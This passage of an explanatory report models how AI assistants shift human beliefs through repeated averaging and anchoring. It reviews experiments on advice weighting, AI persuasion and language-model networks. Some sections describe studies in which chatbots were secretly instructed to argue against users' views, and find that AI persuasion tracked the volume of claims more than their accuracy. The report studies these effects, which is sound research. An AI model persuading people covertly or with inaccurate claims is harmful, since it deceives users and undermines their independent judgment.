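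A fixed node's influence depends on its position in the network as well as the weight others give it. If everyone else listens only to a central hub, and the hub is a fixed node, they all adopt its belief, even if there is another fixed node at the edge of the network. If the hub is an ordinary person and both fixed nodes are at the edge, each fixed node has half the influence on what everyone else ends up believing. An assistant that people consult directly therefore has an advantage over a rival whose views reach them only through an intermediary, unless the intermediary's own belief can change.

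*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* distinguishes its AI from the fixed nodes in related work, such as that of Yildiz and colleagues (2013). Its AI always responds to users at least a little, so its model ends in consensus.

### People who keep some of their original view

A person's own starting belief can also act as a fixed source. Friedkin and Johnsen built a model around this idea. They reasoned that the circumstances that formed a person's first opinion don't go away when discussion begins, so they keep acting on the person in every round. If λ is the weight a person keeps on their starting belief, which this literature often calls stubbornness and which is called anchoring here, then

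x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x(t)

where W is a weight matrix like DeGroot's T. At λ = 0 this is DeGroot's rule. At λ = 1 nobody ever moves.

Between those extremes beliefs still settle, and *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general formula for where they do. With equal anchoring it is

x(∞) = λ[I − (1 − λ)W]⁻¹ x(0)

where I is the identity matrix. Written out as a series, this is λx(0) + λ(1 − λ)W x(0) + λ(1 − λ)²W² x(0) and so on. At λ = 0.3, a person's final belief is 30% their own starting belief, 21% the starting beliefs of the people they listen to, 15% those of the people one step further away, and so on. Distant people count for little, so different parts of a network can stay apart. As *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes, the model usually produces no consensus unless the anchoring is zero.

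Now add a fixed AI. The backward walk still works, but it can stop in two ways. At each step it stops at the current person's starting belief with probability λ, or at the AI with probability (1 − λ)β. Otherwise it moves on to another person and faces the same odds. The AI's share of everyone's final belief is therefore

(1 − λ)β / [λ + (1 − λ)β]

If ties are balanced, so that each person receives as much weight from other people as they give, the population's average would have stayed where it started without the AI. The AI's share is then exactly its pull:

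| Anchoring (λ) | Pull at β = 1% | Pull at β = 5% | Pull at β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 49% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When β and λ are both small, the pull is close to β/(β + λ), so it depends on the weight people give the AI relative to the weight they keep on their starting views. It also depends on how many people use the AI. If users are a random half of a well-mixed population, the average β halves, and at λ = 0.3 the pull falls from 10.4% to 5.5%, whereas in an unanchored population it would stay at 100%.

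Anchored populations also settle quickly. The gap between the average belief and its final value is multiplied by (1 − λ)(1 − β) each round, so at λ = 0.3 and β = 5% it halves in under two rounds.

Anchoring has an even larger effect on an AI that learns slowly from its users. Without anchoring, an AI with ρ = 0.99 and β = 5% has a pull of 83%. If people are anchored and the AI learns from all of them equally, its pull eventually falls to zero. People move back towards their starting beliefs in every round, but nothing brings the AI back to its own, so it drifts until it matches its users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar limit, in which the AI catches up with its user completely and stops exerting any pull. The drift can be slow. At λ = 0.3, the pull first rises towards 10% and then halves about every 77 rounds.

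The pull formula assumes that everyone is equally anchored. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (Xu, Zhu and Guan, 2022) showed that differences in stubbornness can greatly change both the overall opinion and the time people take to reach it. Suppose half the population has λ = 0, the other half has λ = 0.6, and both halves start with the same average belief. If the halves mix completely, a fixed AI with β = 5% has a pull of 10%, just as if everyone had λ = 0.3. If people give only 10% of their social weight to the other half, the pull is 22%. If the halves never talk to each other, it is 52%, because the unanchored half fully adopts the AI's belief and the other half barely moves. A forecast based on the average λ from a survey could therefore be badly wrong for a divided society.

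Anchoring can change which people an outside influence should try to reach. *Resisting Influence* (2018) examined a model in which people hold one of two opinions and sometimes switch back spontaneously to their original one. The best targets are hubs (people with many ties) when people rarely switch back, but people with the fewest ties when switching back is common. A plausible explanation is that hubs switch back before the new opinion can spread, while people with few ties have fewer others competing to influence them.

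Simulated populations of language models show the same sensitivity. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the models systematically distorted beliefs when they exchanged them in words. In unanchored populations, the distortion compounded each round and led to a confident but wrong consensus, while beliefs in anchored populations of the same models shifted only a little.

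Whether a fixed AI moves a population a tenth of the way to its position or all the way thus depends on λ, which DeGroot's rule sets to zero. λ is hard to estimate from short observations. At β = 5%, the pull after three rounds is 14% if λ is 0 and 13% if λ is 0.05. An experimenter could easily miss that difference, but over many more rounds the pull approaches 100% in the first case and 49% in the second.

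## Experiments that test averaging in groups of people and of language models

All the forecasts so far assume that people revise their opinions to something like a weighted average of their own and those they hear, and that they keep doing so when an opinion is repeated. If people ignored repeated opinions, an AI's answer would count only once, and even an AI that never changed its answer would have no more influence than the weight people first gave it. Experimenters have tested both assumptions, mostly in small groups that guess at facts for money.

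### Averaging or inference

The main alternative to averaging is Bayesian updating. A Bayesian infers what they can about the information behind each guess, then uses the rules of probability to combine only what is new. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested both theories on 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. In each group of seven, people sat apart and had a diagram showing who could see whose guesses. The experimenters randomly picked one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Each person received a private clue that was right with probability 5/7 and guessed which bag it was. They then saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

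Since a guess could only be one bag or the other, an averager in this game follows the majority of the guesses they can see, including their own. The theories differ most clearly over what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more ties inside the set than outside it. Once a clan of averagers agrees, it never changes its guess, because every member always sees a majority in favour. Bayesians would sometimes work out from an outsider's guesses that the clan was wrong. The experimenters counted how often people behaved in ways that Bayesians would not:

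| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan keeps a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person who could have worked out the majority of the original clues follows their neighbours away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated from the whole pattern of guesses that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so there may have been no Bayesians among the villagers. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) later showed in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* that copying a better-informed neighbour is optimal less often than the original paper claimed, but the correction doesn't change the paper's experimental results.

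The villagers' behaviour supports a version of DeGroot's model in which people adopt the majority view among themselves and their sources, and this version makes very different predictions about an AI. Take four friends who all listen to one another, and who each also listen to two other people and an AI. If the four agree on a yes-or-no question, each of them sees four votes for their view, including their own, and at most three against, so an AI whose answer never changes will never move them. If they instead exchanged probabilities and averaged them, such an AI would eventually bring them to its position, provided everyone consulted it. The majority rule can also make the AI decisive, since a person whose other sources are evenly split will adopt its answer outright. Close groups like the four friends, called clans, seem to be common. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority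 rule on maps of 75 Indian villages, an average of roughly 20–25% of people got stuck.

Experiments in which people exchange numbers are closer to DeGroot's original rule. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one by Corazzini, Pavesi, Petrovich and Stanca (2012), in which people in groups of four each received a number and tried to estimate the group's average. In their final estimates, they gave extra weight to numbers that had reached them by several routes, as DeGroot's rule predicts.

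### The same opinion heard twice

The economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel named this double counting persuasion bias in 2003. An AI makes it very likely. Suppose a person and two friends all put the chance of a recession at 40%, and the AI's answer is 80%. Each friend asks the AI and gives it a quarter of their weight, which takes them to 50%. The person then asks the AI too and talks to both friends, keeping 40% of the weight on their own view and giving 20% each to the AI and the two friends. The person's new belief is

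0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 52%

The person has moved 12 of the 40 points towards the AI, or 30% of the way, after deciding to give it a weight of only 20%. The other 10% came through the friends. If the person had known that the friends had asked the same AI, they could have counted only the friends' earlier beliefs and stopped at 48%. If the friends had no view of their own and fully adopted the AI's answer, the person reaches 64%, or 60% of the way.

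The pull formulas for DeGroot's model already include this repetition, so they overstate the pull on people who correct for it. The evidence suggests that most people correct for it poorly. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites Enke and Zimmermann's finding that people often neglect the overlap between sources, even in simple settings where the overlap is mechanical. In the paper's own experiment, people guessed one after another, and seeing more of the earlier guesses made them more accurate when those guesses did not share a common social source, a condition that fails for friends who have all consulted one assistant.

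People seem to make some allowance for repetition. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, summarise an experiment by Grimm and Mengel (2020) with groups of seven people connected in a star, a circle or a kite. Each person's private clue was right with probability 4/7. Some participants knew only who their own neighbours were, some also knew how many ties people in the network had, and some saw the whole network. Under simple averaging, this knowledge should not affect behaviour, but it did. Among those who saw the whole network, averaging predicted group outcomes about as well as Bayesian updating did, and predicted individual guesses better.

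Grimm and Mengel found that an adjusted rule worked better than either theory, and it did so again in two further networks. In this rule, people weight all their neighbours equally but keep more weight on their own clue when more of their neighbours are connected to one another. Keeping that extra weight would be a sensible, if crude, way to avoid counting the same information twice.

If people applied that defence to an AI, it would reduce the AI's influence. When someone and their ten friends, who don't know one another, all start consulting the same AI, it becomes an eleventh neighbour connected to each of the other ten. The share of connected pairs among that person's neighbours rises from zero to 18% (10 of 55). But Grimm and Mengel's participants could see the connections on a map, and people often don't know which of their friends' opinions came from an assistant.

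### Groups with a person at the centre

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports the closest human test of a hub. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar, and paid them for accuracy. They put 520 people in 13 networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of ties, and another 520 in 13 networks of 40 where one central member had far more ties than anyone else. The remaining 320 answered alone. Everyone gave three estimates. Between estimates, people in the networks saw their contacts' average estimate but learned nothing about the shape of the network.

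In the networks with a central member, the group's average moved towards that member's estimate, as DeGroot's rule predicts. The size of the predicted shift depends on how much weight people keep on their own estimates. Suppose that 39 people hear only from the central member, who hears from all of them, and that everyone keeps 80% of the weight on their own last estimate. If the 39 begin with the same estimate, they move 20% of the way to the central member's original estimate in the first revision and 32% by the second. With unlimited revisions, the leader-and-followers formula gives 50%, compared with 2.5% if all 40 members had equal influence.

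According to Becker's 2018 dissertation of the same title, a centralised group becomes more accurate only if the central member's belief pulls it towards the truth, which can happen even if the central member is less accurate than the group. Suppose the group's average is 40, the truth is 50 and the central member's estimate is 90. If the group moves 10% of the way towards that estimate, its average becomes 45 and its error falls from 10 to 5. If it moves 32% of the way, the average becomes 56 and the error is 6, still smaller than at the start. If it moves 50% of the way, the average becomes 65 and the error rises to 15. So an AI that errs in the opposite direction from its users can make them more accurate if its pull is small, but less accurate if its pull is large.

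Becker and colleagues found that the average estimate became more accurate in groups whose members were equally connected, while groups with a central member were more likely to become less accurate. In DeGroot's model, the average improves this way if people closer to the truth revise their estimates less after seeing others', which gives them more influence. If accurate people also resist an AI more, its effect would be smallest among the users who know most about the question.

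*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that network structure alone doesn't predict whether social influence helps, because its effect also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. This qualifies Centola's claim, in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), that centralisation is the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Suppose nine people in ten guess that a jar holds 500 sweets, the tenth guesses 10,000, and the truth is 600. The average is 1,450. A central member picked at random will usually be someone who guessed 500, and will pull the average towards the truth. A central member does the most harm when the crowd's plain average is already good.

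The central members in Becker and colleagues' experiment were ordinary participants, and nobody knew they were central. This separates the effect of position from that of reputation, but people who consult an AI know what they are consulting. In Agranov and colleagues' 2026 study, 833 participants played guessing games in networks of 18, with private clues that were right 70% of the time. Several of the networks had one member with ties to everyone else and, by contrast with Becker's experiment, all the players could see this on a map.

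People gave the hub too little weight. In the third round, a player with a better-informed neighbour should often have copied that neighbour's last guess, but players regularly kept their own guess when the two differed. Hubs also held on to their own clue too often when it put them in the minority, which gave other players some reason to distrust them. As a result, groups with a single hub often failed to reach the right answer even when a large majority of members had correct clues.

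Agranov and colleagues then reran one of these networks with a hub who received no clue, and told all the players that the hub had none. This removed over 70% of the errors that hubs originally in the minority had made in combining other players' guesses. More of the players who disagreed with the hub also copied the hub's guess. Players were also more likely to copy a hub whom they had seen change their guess.

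If people treat an AI in the same way, they will give more weight to an assistant that visibly responds to evidence than to one that always repeats its first answer. This would partly offset the advantage that persistence gives an AI in DeGroot's model. For example, if users reacted to an AI with a persistence of 0.99 by cutting its weight from 5% to 1%, its influence would fall from 83% to 50%.

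Agranov and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor Bayesian updating explains their results. Adding random errors to the Bayesian model, giving a person's own guess extra weight in the averaging model, or assuming a mix of the two types of people did not explain them either. They also report that Choi and colleagues (2023), who used networks of 40 people and looked mainly at group outcomes, found that averaging fitted much better than Bayesian updating. Averaging therefore seems to approximate group outcomes reasonably well but to describe individuals poorly. Since people in Agranov and colleagues' experiment moved less than equal weighting implies, a forecast that uses equal weights probably overstates how fast people's beliefs move toward an AI's.

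### Networks of language models

Researchers have run similar experiments on groups made up entirely of language models. The results bear on how the AI node updates, but they are not evidence about how people update.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 764 experiments, mostly with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. In each experiment, a network of 20 copies of the model exchanged messages for 80 rounds on one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or euthanasia. Instructions set each copy's starting position (for, neutral or against) and, in most experiments, how much weight it should keep on its own view. A separate model then scored every message on a scale from opposition to support.

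The copies usually came to agree, but not on the opinion that DeGroot's rule predicts. Yazici and colleagues used the copies' starting opinions and network influence to predict whether a group would end up for, neutral or against. Their predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The final opinion depended little on the starting opinions and much more on the topic. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, opinions drifted towards being in favour.

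The language models' own leanings largely determined what they agreed on, but the averaging rule did predict how quickly they agreed. In DeGroot's model, the speed depends on the network through r, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 ÷ (−ln r) rounds, or 6.6 rounds at r = 0.9. The measured times closely matched this formula.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) measured single updates directly in eight small open models, using 45 claims that were either true, popular falsehoods or unsettled. Each test made it appear that the model had already stated a probability, then usually showed it another agent's probability and recorded its new one. There were 73,080 such exchanges. The weight the model gave the other agent is the change in the model's probability divided by the original gap between the two probabilities.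 For example, a model that moves from 50% to 56% after seeing 80% has given the other agent a weight of 0.2.

Under DeGroot's rule, this weight must lie between 0 and 1. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of new probabilities fell outside the range of the two opinions, though much of this was drift that also occurred when the model was shown no other opinion. In 5% to 24% of exchanges with a sizeable disagreement, the model moved away from the other agent's view, which no table of non-negative weights can represent.

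If a small drift raises a group's average belief by two percentage points each round, the average goes from 30% to 90% in 30 rounds, whatever the group's network looks like. Dhayalkar tested groups of 12 real agents in four kinds of network and found that changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, four of the eight models ended up confidently believing false claims. Making the messages assertive, hedged or long-winded, with everything else held constant, shifted the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

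Dhayalkar also added committed agents to the simulations, with their probability fixed at 0.95. If the other agents had averaged, each giving half its weight to one random neighbour per round, committed agents making up 10% of the group would have moved the others 79% of the way to 0.95 in 30 rounds, a rise of 0.35 from a starting average of 0.5. The committed agents moved the average by at most 0.15, and mostly they spread the others' beliefs apart instead of moving them towards 0.95. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of simulations that ended in consensus fell from 100% to zero.

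Both studies used models much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, so their numbers may not apply to those assistants. Instructions can also change how much weight a model gives its starting beliefs. When Liu and colleagues told models to stay anchored to them, the models typically gave those beliefs about three-quarters of the weight. An assistant usually doesn't carry one user's opinion into its conversation with the next, so the closest real equivalent of these exchanges is a long conversation with one person.

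Still, the drift suggests a change to the equation for the AI's output, in which nothing brings the AI back to its own position. Suppose instead that each new output also includes a small fraction κ of its original position ν:

AI's next output = κν + (1 − κ) × [ρ × (its present output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of its users' beliefs)]

If people keep no weight on their starting views, beliefs can then settle only at ν, because anywhere else the AI would still be moving back towards ν. The pull is 100% for any κ above zero, as it is for an AI that ignores its users. The pull is smaller if people keep some weight on their starting views. With λ = 0.3, β = 5% and ρ = 0.99, the pull of an AI that learns from all its users equally no longer fades to zero. If κ is 1%, it settles at 5.5%, about half the pull of a fixed AI.

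## How much weight people give to what an AI tells them

The forecasts so far used AI weights of 1%, 5% or 20%, round numbers that illustrate the formulas but come from no measurement. A realistic β has two parts, because an answer can only move people who see it. Let c be the chance that a person gets the AI's answer to a question in one round, and let w be the fraction of the distance towards that answer that they then move. On average,

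β = c × w

The average β is 10% whether a tenth of the population asks the AI and believes it completely or everyone asks and moves a tenth of the way toward its answer. In a well-mixed population, the average belief ends up the same in both cases. Most experiments measure only w, because the experimenters make sure that everyone sees the answer. The number of users is evidence only about c.

### How far a single answer moves people

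Psychologists measure w with a quantity called *weight of advice*. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice, and makes a second estimate:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 500 and changes their guess to 441 has given the advice a weight of 0.41. If they heard nothing else between the two guesses, this is the advice's weight in DeGroot's rule.

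Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants play city managers who forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast, participants saw a recommendation labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant, the city's own AI system or a human expert, though the researchers had fixed all the recommendations in advance. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI, 0.38 for the city's AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

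Fitting one weight to all the rounds with a given source gave higher weights: 0.55 for the personal AI, 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for the expert. This method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, so people seem to have moved a larger fraction of the way toward the advice when they disagreed with it more. The city's AI had the lowest weight by one method and the highest by the other, and the margins of error overlap heavily, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people weight an AI's advice differently from a human expert's.

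The results do support the idea that people divide a limited amount of weight among their sources. When participants saw both AIs' recommendations at once, the fitted weights were only 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.37 on the city's AI. Participants kept 0.35 on their own first forecast, about as much as when they saw only the city's AI, so adding a second adviser mainly reduced the weight on the first.

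These weights are probably near the top of the range for real questions. The participants knew little about the city and scored points for accuracy, so they had good reasons to use the advice. The averages also count any movement away from the advice as zero, which hides people who react against it.

Assistants often give a verdict instead of a number. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid's *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, each extra 10 points of disagreement between the verdict and a participant's first answer went with about 2.6 points of extra movement, as averaging with a constant weight of 0.26 would produce.

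Averaging failed when people already agreed with the verdict. If "more likely over 21" counts as a belief of 75%, then under averaging someone who starts at 95% should come down a little. On average, people who already put the chance above about 62% didn't respond to that verdict, and those who put it below 31% didn't respond to the opposite one. Individuals varied, and fewer than half showed a clear cut-off.

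If people treat an assistant's verdicts this way, it can persuade those who disagree with it to lean towards its view, but it can't make those who already agree more certain. The pull formula should then use a position of about 62% for the assistant, even if it gives the same verdict every time.

### When the AI argues its case

A bare recommendation comes without reasons, but people can ask an assistant to explain itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group who chatted about something non-political:

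| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours researching them. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. If participants started 50 points from the position argued for, which is only a guess, they gave the AI a weight of about 0.26 and the uncoached debaters a weight of 0.17.

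The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. An averaging model assigns the weight to the source, but here the weight depended heavily on the length of the replies, which a developer can change with a single instruction.

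Persuasion depended much less on whether the claims were true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, people weight sources by the quality of their information, so an inaccurate AI would have little influence. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could not have done that reliably, at least within one conversation.

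Ratings of trust appear to be a poor substitute for measuring how much weight people give an AI's advice, because people may find an AI convincing without changing their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human adviser and its advice as considerably more convincing. Yet average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

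One reason for the null result is that the AI suggested donations close to what people gave without advice. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged only £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. The AI's average was about £6 more than people gave without advice, so a weight of 0.41 would have raised donations by less than £3, which is within the study's margin of error. Using £97 as the AI's position would have overstated the gap about tenfold. To forecast how far an assistant will shift beliefs, researchers need to know what it tells users in real conversations, and its answers to a questionnaire may not predict that well.

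The model's instructions matter too. Maier and colleagues told the model only that a user would ask for advice about the donation. Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to raise money for Save the Children, and participants gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence.

### How often people ask

ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, according to which ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, and handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. But c, the chance that a particular person asks about a particular question in a given period, can be tiny even for an assistant with a billion users.

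The best public figures on political use of an AI assistant are for Anthropic's Claude. Political use reached a peak on the day of the US midterm elections in November 2026, when about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures for the last week of September, when 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

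Most of these users wanted information. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which defines politics more narrowly, found that about 0.5% of conversations in April and May 2026 were political and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The figures may not apply to other assistants, because a survey by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that only about 4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week.

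Anthropic noticed an exception in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention, where people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Many voters have no opinion yet on these questions, so the people who ask may adopt most of what they read. Claude could therefore shift beliefs substantially on a few obscure questions even if the average c across politics is low.

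Small obstacles can lower c as well. In ten rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed in a code within a time limit. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters but in only 24.6% when it had ten, partly because more attempts failed with the longer code. The fitted weight on the recommendation was 0.28 when the city's AI was also giving advice. If participants gave it that weight whenever they saw it, β would be about 0.14 with the four-character code and 0.07 with the ten-character code. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the codes may not explain the whole drop. Use also varied widely among the 69 participants, 20 of whom never obtained the recommendation in those rounds and three of whom obtained it every time.

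### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured c and w together by changing what an assistant said in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

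In the largest group, 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It could make this argument at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. One of these groups also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

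The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

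| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

All the changes are in the direction the chatbot argued for. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from about zero to 0.07 standard deviations, so even the upper end is far below the effect of the open conversation.

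Limited exposure explains only part of the difference. The share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points under the covert instructions. Dividing the effect by that increase gives 0.068 standard deviations for the people the arguments reached, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The arguments were also much shorter in covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open ones. The smaller effect of these shorter arguments fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that greater volume is more persuasive.

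In the model of a fixed AI, every further exposure moves people closer to its position. But in weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, attitudes did not drift steadily in the direction the chatbot argued. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to argue its position. The top third heard its arguments 2.4 times as often as the bottom third but moved no further. However, if the effect were proportional to the number of conversations containing those arguments, the top third would have moved about 0.05 standard deviations and the bottom third about 0.02, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference reliably.

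People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its assistant argue more forcefully might therefore raise w but lose users, which would lower c.

The experiment does not measure pull, because the chatbot had no single position. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. If everyone had moved 0.05 points in the direction it argued for, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.01. An assistant with a consistent lean would push everyone the same way, but many of its users would already agree with it, and Kovach and colleagues' results suggest those users would hardly move.

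Velez and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants passed the arguments on. The participants were scattered across three states, so most of their friends were probably using an ordinary assistant or none. In the averaging models, much of the long-run influence of an AI with a fixed position comes from people repeating that position to one another.

Other features of the design could make the estimate too high or too low. People's views on basic income are probably easier to change than their views on most political questions, and the payments and home-page changes created more opportunities to discuss it than ordinary use would. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. At 64 conversations per person over eight weeks, that works out to about one conversation on abortion for every 40 people, one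 on immigration for every five and one on the war for every two. But the researchers also gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them warier.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Small shifts in belief, repeated for years, add up to much more if each one lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, with a median of 10. Among the people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations were also undetectable after about four and a half months.

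Velez and colleagues saw faster fading in a pilot on their platform. For about a week, the chatbot argued to half the participants that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The first group's attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the second group's. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. The main experiment weakly suggests the same fading. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had a natural opening for basic income in the day before the final survey, 0.06 among those who had one in the last week, and 0.03 overall. But those people weren't a random sample, and the researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the effect was so small.

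A smaller experiment found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that argued for a milder or harsher judgement. When it argued for leniency, average ratings on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and they were at 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued against the side of the scale a person had chosen, so some of the shift could have come from the tendency of extreme ratings to become less extreme when repeated. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this explanation out. The result is still weak evidence against the two larger studies, because only 47 people took part in the follow-up and two weeks is a short time.

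The model with anchoring predicts this kind of fading. Once the AI stops, the shift in a population's average belief is multiplied by 1 − λ each round. If a round is eight weeks, the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months implies a λ of about 0.3. The social media pilot implies a λ of about 0.8, though with a very wide margin of error.

### An illustrative forecast

These results give rough values of β, as an illustration and not as an estimate for any real assistant. If eight weeks is one round and the AI's position is 2.5 points from the average person's on the five-point scale, the covert shift of 0.05 points implies a β of 0.05 ÷ 2.5 = 0.02. The arguments reached about half of the people, so w was about 0.04 for those they reached. The open conversation, which everyone assigned to it was meant to have, implies a weight of 0.49 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.2. The distance of 2.5 points is a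 guess. At the largest possible distance, 4 points, β would be about 0.01 and the weight for the open conversation about 0.12.

Now suppose that a fixed AI pushes everyone towards the same position, with a β of 0.02 in every eight-week round. The formula for an anchored population gives:

| Anchoring (λ) | Pull | Time to cover half of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 15 weeks |
| 0.05 | 28% | 1.5 years |
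| 0 | 100% | 5 years |

A β of 0.2 would raise the pull at λ = 0.3 to 32%, but only if everyone had an open, one-sided conversation about the same question every eight weeks for years, which is hard to imagine for most questions. Immigration came up in about one conversation for every five people on Velez and colleagues' platform. Even if each of those conversations had a weight of 0.2, β would be about 0.04 and the pull at λ = 0.3 would be about 8%. For abortion, the pull would be about 1%.

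The follow-up surveys seem to support the first row of the table, since they imply a λ of 0.3 or more if people drifted back because they were attached to their original views. But their friends could have caused the same drift. Suppose that people have no anchoring and give 30% of their weight in each round to friends who never spoke to the AI. A shift in one person's belief would then also shrink by about 30% per round, as it would with a λ of 0.3.

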